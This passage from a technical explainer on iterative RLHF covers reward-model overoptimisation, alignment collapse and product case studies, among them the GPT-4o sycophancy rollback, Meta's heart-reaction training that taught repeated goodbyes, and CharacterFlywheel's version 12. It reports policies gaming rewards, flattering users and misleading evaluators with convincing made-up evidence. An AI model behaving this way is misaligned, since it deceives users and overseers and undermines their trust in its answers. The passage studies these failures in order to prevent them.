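The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters did little better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did almost as well as keeping all the data. This could help a developer who has to delete old comparisons but may keep the models trained on them.

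The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

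A policy has trouble recovering because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces. If 99.9 per cent of its answers open with the apology, a batch of 16 answers to one prompt has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing at least one without it, so even a perfectly repaired reward model would almost never have a better answer to reward. Restarting from the SFT model, which rarely apologises, supplies plenty of alternatives, but it also throws away real improvements that the policy has to learn again.

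COOL RLHF similarly kept all earlier human preferences and started its policy from the SFT model. These results support that design only if the new labels are correct, as a gold model's labels are by definition.

### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less optimistic about repeated rounds. The policy generates the answers that people compare, so it affects what the next reward model learns. PPO and similar methods ignore this effect because they treat the reward model as fixed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the policy then moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, a failure they call alignment collapse.

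They derive the reward that a policy would maximise if its training took the next reward model into account:

effective reward(y) = r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩

Here r(y) is the ordinary score of answer y. The influence I(y) describes how the reward model's parameters would change if its training gave y slightly more weight. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that most increases the average score of the policy's answers. The inner product ⟨g, I(y)⟩ is positive if giving y more weight would raise that average and negative if it would lower it.

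Suppose the current reward model gives the apologetic answer a score of 3, but the answer is worth only 1. If the policy gives this answer often, annotators will mark it down and the next reward model will score it lower. The second term subtracts that drop in advance, while standard training uses only the score of 3.

The exact formula isn't a safe target, though, because it could favour an answer for leading the next reward model to raise the scores of other answers, whether or not they deserve it. It also takes far too much computation for a large model. The researchers therefore test a simpler correction based on each answer's effect on its own score. It lowers the reward of an overrated answer and raises that of an underrated one, roughly in proportion to the error. With a correction of half the error, the apologetic answer drops from 3 to 2. A plain answer that scores 2 but is worth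 2.5 rises to 2.25 and now ranks first.

Computing that error requires the true preferences, so a second version estimates it from how the last update changed the reward model's preference between two answers. If the update weakened the preference for an answer, the method treats that answer as still overrated. During training, this estimate had the right sign about 93 per cent of the time.

The researchers tried both versions on a Llama chat model with 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest score, with or without a correction. Each selected answer also supplied a new comparison for the reward model. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions.

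| Correction, against standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the error | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The second result is the relevant one for developers, because they don't have true preferences for every candidate answer, but the evidence for it is weak. Almost half of the comparisons were ties. The researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), and they trained each policy only once.

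The first result has a different weakness. The "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the same Llama model, and an answer counted as better if that copy assigned its text a higher probability. A correction based on this standard pulls the policy back towards the text of the model it started from, much as a KL penalty would. This might explain some of the wins, and a comparison with a KL penalty would have tested it. The comparisons also left out the starting model, so they don't show that standard training had made the answers worse.

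The clearest evidence of collapse comes from a simulation that used a small neural network as the reward model and a known formula for true value. Under standard training, the policy first improved and then drifted away from the best answer. It reached the best answer when training used the correction based on true values.

### Where the two studies agree

Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds reduce overoptimisation. Gauthier and colleagues, who used a very different training loop, argue that repeated rounds can make it worse.

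| | Wolf and colleagues, best set-up | Gauthier and colleagues, 1B model | Gauthier and colleagues, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback used in each update | All rounds | Newest comparisons | Latest 50 answers |
| Policy after each update | Restarts from the SFT model | Continues | Continues |
| Trainable part of the reward model | All 70 or 160 million parameters | Final layer only | Two layers of 32 units |
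| Policy training between updates | 6,000 PPO steps | Four prompts | 15 gradient steps |

Each study also includes a result similar to the other's. When Wolf and colleagues let the policy continue from round to round, it overoptimised and did not recover. When Gauthier and colleagues kept the full history of feedback in their simulation, standard training came close to the best answer without any correction. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units also removed most of the collapse, but increasing the memory from 1 to 500 recent answers did not reliably help.

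The studies disagree much less than their titles suggest. Repeated rounds are risky when the reward model loses what it learned from old feedback or is too simple to represent what people want, and when the policy keeps flaws from earlier rounds. Fixing one of these problems can be enough to make repeated rounds work, at least at this scale. Policies that restarted from the SFT model improved even when the reward model was trained on only the latest comparisons. In the simulation, training the reward model on the full history was enough even though the policy never restarted.

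Neither study tested whether the correction helps a loop that already keeps all its data and restarts the policy. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, so the correction might still help. A developer would do better to try those two simpler changes first, since neither requires estimating the reward model's errors.

Extra parameters also can't make up for a missing condition when preferences conflict, so each round of new labels may pull an unconditional reward model towards whichever group supplied more of them.

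### Updating the reward model during training

Developers can update the reward model at every training step instead of waiting for a round to end. People can't label answers that fast, so the new feedback has to come from somewhere else.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule-based checker to help update the reward model on mathematics problems. At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores them against a reference answer. The checker then picks a correct solution, another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer, and the reward model trains on the pair. The checker misses many correct solutions because it can't parse their format, but when it accepts a solution, it is right about 96 per cent of the time, so the positive examples are reliable.

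With a fixed reward model, the average reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while accuracy on the test problems fell. When the reward model was updated, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests for two small models.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
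| Rule-based checker only | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints 38.9 for the fixed reward model with Qwen, but the five scores average 29.2.)

Updating the reward model prevented a severe failure, but the result was only half a percentage point better than using the checker alone. Because the method depends on that checker, in chat it might work only for the parts of an answer that a program can test, such as a loan interest calculation or a required format.

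*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model without any outside feedback. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as input. These are the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing an answer. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, labels the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains a small part of the reward model on the pair. A second loss term spreads out the scores within each group of answers.

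On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by a language model, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent. The hidden states seem to matter, because updating only the final scoring layer without them gave a win rate of 31.0 per cent, and replacing them with random noise gave 25.4 per cent.

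These gains are real, but R2M has no direct way to detect that its top-scoring answer is bad. Suppose the apologetic answer scores highest and the plain one lowest. R2M labels the apologetic answer as preferred, and the Bradley-Terry loss widens the gap between their scores. Only a human label or some other outside check can reverse that preference. R2M is therefore better suited to keeping a reward model accurate within a round than to replacing the comparisons between rounds.

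### When the new labels are wrong

Repeated rounds rely on people being able to recognise a bad answer. That assumption is reasonable for the apology, but weaker for a confident, well-organised answer with a false claim in the middle.

Suppose a policy has learned to support wrong answers with convincing details, and annotators prefer these to plain correct answers 65 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy trained on those choices multiplies the odds of giving a wrong answer rather than the correct one by nearly 500. Collecting more of these labels only increases the reward model's confidence in the error, and keeping all the old data carries the error into later rounds.

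The best-known experiment on this problem is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer to a reading question against a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. RLHF barely changed how often the answers were correct, but people approved them more often. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

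| Task and training reward | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the later answers. On programming, they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On reading tasks, the trained model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions.

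In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code for the study by Wen and colleagues. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The critique mainly concerns the training, so the human judgements may still illustrate how badly people can evaluate answers from a policy that has learned to exploit its reward.

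*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar evidence, though it measured something slightly different. RLHF raised the share of answers that received a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Ratings and misleading language can therefore rise together, though this doesn't prove that the evaluators missed the problem in any particular answer.

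Developers can check for sycophancy before they retrain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured how far rewards favoured agreement across several models and datasets, and this measure predicted whether training would make the policy more or less sycophantic. Developers can check new labels in a similar way, using pairs in which one answer accepts a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the labels usually favour the agreeing answer, they will train the reward model to encourage sycophancy.

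The general remedy is to give some annotators better conditions than the rest, such as more time, reference material, tools for checking code, or expert colleagues. Developers can also mix in questions with known answers and record how often annotators approve wrong answers. If annotators judge 200 wrong answers from the old policy and 200 from the new one, a rise in the approval rate from 40 to 55 per cent is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The questions should be equally hard in both sets.

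### A procedure for one round

The steps below combine COOL RLHF's two paths with the safeguards that the later studies suggest.

1. **Sample answers.** Use the SFT model, an early checkpoint and a late checkpoint on the same fresh prompts, under every condition. Keep the prompts for testing separate.
2. **Look for hacks.** Count the phrases and formats that have become more common since the SFT model, and read the highest-scoring answers in each condition.
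3. **Ask people about each suspect feature.** Show annotators the same answer with and without it. Patch the feature if almost nobody values it. If people hold stable and opposing preferences, revise the conditions.
4. **Write the patch.** Start with 20 to 100 pairs that differ in little else, spread over several conditions. Include cases where the feature is appropriate, and hold back some pairs for testing.
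5. **Order the slower labels.** Have annotators compare answers from all three stages, with known-answer questions mixed in. If they approve more wrong answers than in the previous round, send that type of question to people with more time or expertise before using the labels.
6. **Retrain the reward model.** Start from the same initial weights as before and use all the comparisons that have passed these checks, including those from earlier rounds. Record the round and condition of each pair so that a faulty batch is easy to remove.
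7. **Test the repair.** Add the feature to held-out answers where it serves no purpose, and measure the average change in score. It should be close to zero or slightly negative. Then repeat the swap test and check accuracy on older comparisons, in case the patch damaged something else.
8. **Retrain the policy from the SFT model.** Save regular checkpoints and count the patched feature in each. Have people compare the best checkpoint with the previous round's policy without knowing which is which, and keep the previous policy if the new one isn't better.

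Slow-path labels that arrive after step 6 go into the next round. The developers should still read them straight away, because any hack they reveal may be simple enough to patch before the current policy finishes training.

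## What happened when chat products trained on user feedback

The controlled studies of repeated rounds relied on gold models or small groups of annotators. Developers of a chat product can instead collect feedback from the people who asked the questions, and can try a new policy on some of them before a full release. They usually do this with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign some users to the new policy and others to the old one, then compare a measure such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. Any difference beyond chance comes from the policy. OpenAI and Meta have published accounts of what happened in three such products.

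### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's existing rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published the weights, but adding a reward to any weighted sum can rank a flattering answer above a frank one, even if the older rewards stay the same.

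Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone. None of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

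By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This case is poor evidence that thumbs data alone caused the sycophancy. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Another possible cause is the system message the update launched with, which had unintended effects according to Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Retraining without the thumbs reward would have helped separate these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't reported doing this. The case is much better evidence that A/B tests can miss such problems, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days even though it had just done well in one.

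### How OpenAI has measured sycophancy since

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first figures. The company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

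The live A/B test addressed part of what went wrong in April by measuring sycophancy as well as approval, but the figures depend on the scorer. If the same or a similar scorer supplied the training reward, the policy may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects. People who had not seen the scores could check this by rating a sample of the answers.

OpenAI also kept using user feedback in GPT-5, where a router decides which model answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include users' preferences, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

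OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that it says cut unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a heading for mental health tests with simulated users, but none for sycophancy in its chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment. The GPT-5 figures are the latest direct measurements OpenAI is known to have published.

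Outside tests suggest that the wider problem remains. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed correct climate answers from 15 models. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give separate results for each model, so it can't show whether OpenAI's training worked.

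### Heart reactions in Meta AI

In a much cleaner experiment, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The versions differed only in how strongly training rewarded the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to an answer.

Users give a heart to only about one answer in 1,000. The researchers built a dataset of a million answers, raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether an answer would get one. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearted answers was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may arise because people who like the product more both give more hearts and keep using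 it.

The heart model predicted heart reactions well. Across ten earlier chat models, none trained directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions during A/B tests.

The researchers trained the policy on a weighted combination of rewards, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. They then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

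| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one. Those percentages mean little, because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual scale, a gap of 0.25 is a noticeable but not severe loss, since the helpfulness model would predict that people prefer the original version's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

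The 28 per cent rise is much larger than chance would be likely to produce. The 9.7 per cent rise is less certain, because its p-value is 0.034 and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may send many.

Most of the visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

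The policy also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. In one example at a weight of 0.1, the policy answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. At 0.3, when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions ended answers with a question about half as often as the original.

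The researchers report visible reward hacking (these repeated farewells) only at a weight of 0.3. But about three-fifths of the increase in "bye" had already happened at 0.1, so that weight probably produced a milder form of the same behavior.

The farewells seem to account for few of the extra hearts. Per million answers, the strongest version produced about 280 more hearts than the original and about 20,800 more answers containing "bye". The training data suggest that an answer containing "bye" has one extra chance in 1,000 of getting a heart. At that rate, the additional farewells would account for only about 21 of the 280 hearts, so a policy can pick up an annoying habit even when the reward for it is very small.

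The training set-up may have made this easier. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently did not score answers to prompts from the hearts set. A needless farewell in those answers went unpenalized unless the KL penalty discouraged it. The researchers suggest giving the heart reward only to answers that also score high on helpfulness. They expect this to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it elsewhere, but they haven't tested it.

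The heart reward also conflicted with safety. Users rarely react warmly to refusals, even appropriate ones, so the heart model sometimes penalised them. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias. The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

Only the heart weight changed, so the experiment is good evidence that the reward caused both the extra hearts and the farewells, although there was only one training run at each weight. Predicted hearts rose by 18 and 33 per cent, and real hearts rose too, so this was not overoptimisation in the sense of Gao and colleagues, at least if hearts are the gold reward. A more accurate heart model would not have solved the problem, because users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye.

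### CharacterFlywheel and version 12

In another Meta product, the reward and the outcome did diverge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users create AI characters and talk to them. The first seven generations preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight went to users between August 2024 and March 2025.

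The team aimed for engagement and measured it in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week when a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among active users. Neither metric can directly reward a single answer, so trained annotators compared how engaging answers were, and reward models learned from their choices. For each new version, the team collected recent conversations, updated the reward models, trained the policy and ran a seven-day A/B test.

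The table shows the results after launch. A win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the previous version's, on prompts from internal testers or users.

| Version | Win rate, internal prompts (%) | Win rate, user prompts (%) | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7 | 52.2 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 59.4 | 53.6 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
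| 10 | 65.8 | 63.7 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 63.7 | 66.5 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 43.7 | 70.7 | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 57.3 | 58.8 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 57.3 | 68.1 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 50.3 | 55.7 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements, but version 8's breadth fell slightly, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both measures by more than chance would explain. Some of the gains also came from new features rather than better training. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7 per cent in an A/B test, and version 10 let the characters send pictures unprompted.

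Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user prompts, but engagement depth fell and engagement breadth did not change. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy into answers that the reward model could not score reliably, and that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations used to train that model. On internal prompts, the reward model scored the previous version higher. This test was run offline, so it could warn of the problem before the week's engagement figures were available.

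The team also blames heavy use of emoji, but on its internal prompts, emoji appeared in 16.7 per cent of version 12's answers, compared with more than 20 per cent for every version up to the eighth. The number of emoji per answer may still have risen.

A separate experiment showed that such a habit can develop even when the reward model doesn't reward it. The researchers removed every emoji from the reward model's input, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per answer over 120 training steps, apparently because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Repairing the reward model would not have fixed this, so the team now cleans the training prompts too.

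### The safeguards that followed

After version 12, the team treated a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of overfitting. It also aimed for win rates of about 60 per cent and set a ceiling of 65 per cent.

The evidence for that ceiling is thin. Versions 11, 12 and 14 all exceeded 65 per cent on user prompts, but versions 11 and 14 had the largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limits, although version 14 reached 68.1 per cent. The gap between win rates fits the results better, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Because there was only one failure, developers should treat either number as a reason to investigate and not as a proven limit.

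The team also avoided using predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It had found four biases in them:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- They tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The share of positive ratings varies by use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.
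- A rating may reflect the mood of earlier messages more than the latest answer.

Users' habit of rating at the end also explains the farewells in the heart experiment. The team still predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only as extra scores when selecting examples for supervised fine-tuning. This applies much less optimisation pressure than using them to reward the policy at every step.

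Regular updates to the reward model also mattered. One reward model ranked only 50 to 55 per cent of comparisons correctly, barely better than guessing, on the next batch of annotators' live conversations with the characters, which came only four to six weeks later. Its successor, whose training included the new batch, got 63 to 67 per cent right. In another A/B test, a policy trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations had 10.6 per cent more depth than one trained on older prompts. These results support the case for online rounds in a real product, though neither comparison tested whether fresh data would have prevented version 12's failure.

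Each A/B test shows whether a version changed engagement, but not which of its many changes was responsible. The explanation for version 12 is therefore plausible but unproven. The team didn't report retraining version 12 with less reinforcement learning to see whether engagement recovered.

### What an A/B test can detect

The three cases differ in how close the reward was to the outcome that the developers tested.

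| Case | Reward under suspicion | Outcome in the A/B test | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings | Thumbs ratings, preferences, usage | Use after release, and testers' doubts before it |
| Meta AI, weight 0.3 | Predicted hearts | Hearts | Reading answers and counting "bye" |
| CharacterFlywheel, version 12 | Annotators' view of what is engaging | Engagement over a week | The A/B test, and the gap between win rates |

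An A/B test that measures user approval can't detect a policy that has learned to exploit it. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, a flattering policy wins the test, and a larger test only increases confidence in the wrong result. The test of version 12 detected the problem because it measured what users did, while the reward came from annotators' judgements. The policy could score well on the reward model without making people use the product more.

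The different outcome also has to be one that the suspected hack would leave unchanged or make worse. OpenAI's A/B tests tracked usage as well as approval and still didn't reveal the problem, and flattery may raise both. For the farewells, the outcome could be how often users have to repeat a request after the policy tries to end the conversation. For sycophancy, it could be how often the policy accepts a false claim.

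Optimising for different user signals can also teach opposite faults. Rewarding hearts taught Meta's policy to end conversations too early, while rewarding continued conversation could teach a policy to keep people talking when they want to leave. That hack would then look like a success in an A/B test on engagement. Testing each policy on both signals would make either fault easier to see.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group when users want different things. Suppose a new policy makes 98 per cent of users 3 per cent more active, and the other 2 per cent stop using the product because it now gives them bad advice. Average activity still rises by about 0.9 per cent. Developers can separate the results by use, as Meta did for hearts, but a small group with a serious complaint may still be too small to measure. Its members may also have no use or background in common that the developers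 recorded. Reading a sample of conversations from people who left would help more than calculating the average more precisely.

### Is engagement what users want?

The case for training on engagement starts with the weaknesses of annotators. Han and colleagues argue that annotators apply guidelines that researchers wrote, while real users have their own goals and values. Someone who returns to a product every day probably gets something from it. Enjoyment is a large part of the purpose of an entertainment product such as a role-playing character, so it would be odd for a developer to ignore it.

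Engagement and quality can also improve together. In CharacterFlywheel, the share of test answers in which characters broke the instructions of the users who created them fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8. The team also had annotators label these violations, so the improvement did not come from engagement alone.

The argument against optimising for engagement is that people return to things that do them little good. The Korean-language article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford. After one conversation with a flattering model about a personal conflict, participants felt surer that they were right and were less willing to apologise or make peace. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault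 fell from 75 to 50 per cent.

A smaller experiment found a similar split between liking and benefit. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the agreeable one.

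Neither experiment shows that people would regret their choice. A participant who preferred agreement might still prefer it a month later, and some people with relationship problems need reassurance more than argument. But the Stanford result also affects the person who doesn't get the apology, who isn't the one using the chatbot. No measure of users' engagement, short-term or long-term, includes that person's interests. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction has the same problem, since the flattered participants wanted to come back.

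Engagement is therefore reasonable evidence of enjoyment but poor evidence that advice was good. A user who spends longer with a fictional character is probably having a better time. But a user who gets a clear answer to the painkiller question may close the app at once, and a policy that keeps that person chatting for ten minutes has probably failed. To judge advice, developers could ask a random sample of users a week later whether they followed it and how it turned out. Such surveys are slow and many people won't reply, but a flattering answer that led to a bad decision is less likely to score well on them than on a thumbs-up button.

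## Testing whether a scheme holds as optimisation increases

To test whether a training scheme holds up, developers have to measure quality repeatedly as optimisation increases, in ways the training couldn't influence. A single A/B test compares two finished policies, so it can't show whether the new one is still improving or has already peaked. Developers should also decide beforehand which results would count against the scheme, because after a long run some score will almost always have gone up.

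### A test that a scheme can fail

Suppose the developers plan to release a policy at about 20 nats of KL divergence from the SFT model. They train it well past that point, save checkpoints at 5, 20, 60 and 150 nats, and have judges compare each checkpoint's answers with the SFT model's. The scheme fails if the win rate starts falling before 20 nats while the proxy reward is still rising. If the win rate starts falling later, that only shows how much margin the release has.

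Tests also need a baseline, such as an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons, and should compare the schemes at their own best checkpoints. A scheme that only slows the policy's optimisation will look better at the end of a long run, even if it never produces better answers. The KL penalty had roughly this effect in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

The judges must have had no part in training, which rules out the reward model, any model that labelled its data, and any judge that helped choose the checkpoint. Blind comparisons by people are best, and should include some questions with known answers to catch persuasive mistakes. Model judges can cover more prompts but should come from a different family than the models used in training. The scheme has failed if scores improve only with judges that took part in training or share a family with the models used in it.

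With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, a fall from 66 to 58 per cent is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. But if the developers used those comparisons to choose the best of five equally good checkpoints, the chosen one would look about 2.6 percentage points better than it is. They should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

They then separate the results by condition and by annotator group. In this invented example, 60 per cent of annotators want detailed medical answers and 40 per cent want cautious ones. The last three columns give win rates over the SFT model.

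| KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Everyone (%) | Detail group (%) | Caution group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 61 | 71 | 46 |
| 60 | 3.1 | 60 | 76 | 36 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 52 | 66 | 30 |

The overall figure looks good up to 60 nats, but at that point the caution group clearly prefers the SFT model, and it may have started to at 20 nats. Between 5 and 60 nats, one group likes the answers more while the other likes them less, which suggests a preference conflict. Between 60 and 150 nats, both groups like the answers less while the proxy reward still rises, which suggests reward hacking. More online rounds might fix the reward hacking but probably not the preference conflict. The scheme fails if any group or condition does clearly worse than under the SFT model, unless the developers accepted that loss in advance.

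Small groups need extra annotators. If a group supplies 50 of the 500 comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is 7 percentage points, and even a true win rate of 40 per cent could easily look like chance. Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms, since about one in 20 will look like a failure at the usual 5 per cent threshold even if nothing is wrong. Any apparent failure should be checked on fresh prompts.

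Length needs its own control. One way is to fit this formula to the comparisons:

log-odds of winning = a + b · log(length ratio)

Here a is the log-odds that the new policy wins when both answers are equally long. Say its answers are 50 per cent longer and win 60 per cent of the time. If b is 1, length contributes log(1.5), or about 0.405, which equals the log-odds of a 60 per cent win rate. That leaves a at zero, so the policy would win only half of the comparisons at equal length. The developers should still have people check whether the extra text was useful or only padding.

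After each online round, the developers repeat all of this with the same judges and prompts, plus a batch of new prompts. A round fails if its best checkpoint doesn't beat the previous round's best, or if a previously patched exploit comes back.

The last step is to remove one component at a time. For COOL RLHF, the most useful experiment would train four versions, with and without conditions and with one round or three. All four need the same total number of comparisons, because otherwise the three-round versions might do better just from having more data. With three random seeds, this takes 24 policy runs (one per round), which is feasible with a small model. The developers can then remove the patches or the focal loss from the full version. If removing a component doesn't change the curves, that component is unnecessary.

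### InternLM2 before and after RLHF

The published evidence for COOL RLHF covers only a small part of this test. Cai and colleagues compared the SFT models with the released chat models at two sizes.

| Test | Scored by | 7B, SFT | 7B, RLHF | 20B, SFT | 20B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | A judge model | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
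| CompassArena (win rate, %) | GPT-4 Turbo | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| AlignBench (out of 10) | CritiqueLLM | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (accuracy, %) | Fixed rules | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| LongBench (average score) | Reference answers | 48.1 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 44.8 |

Scores rose on all four benchmarks graded by language models, which contain open-ended questions in English (AlpacaEval and MT-Bench) and Chinese (CompassArena and AlignBench). They fell on IFEval and LongBench, which are scored automatically. IFEval checks whether answers obey exact instructions, such as including a keyword, and LongBench tests work with long documents.

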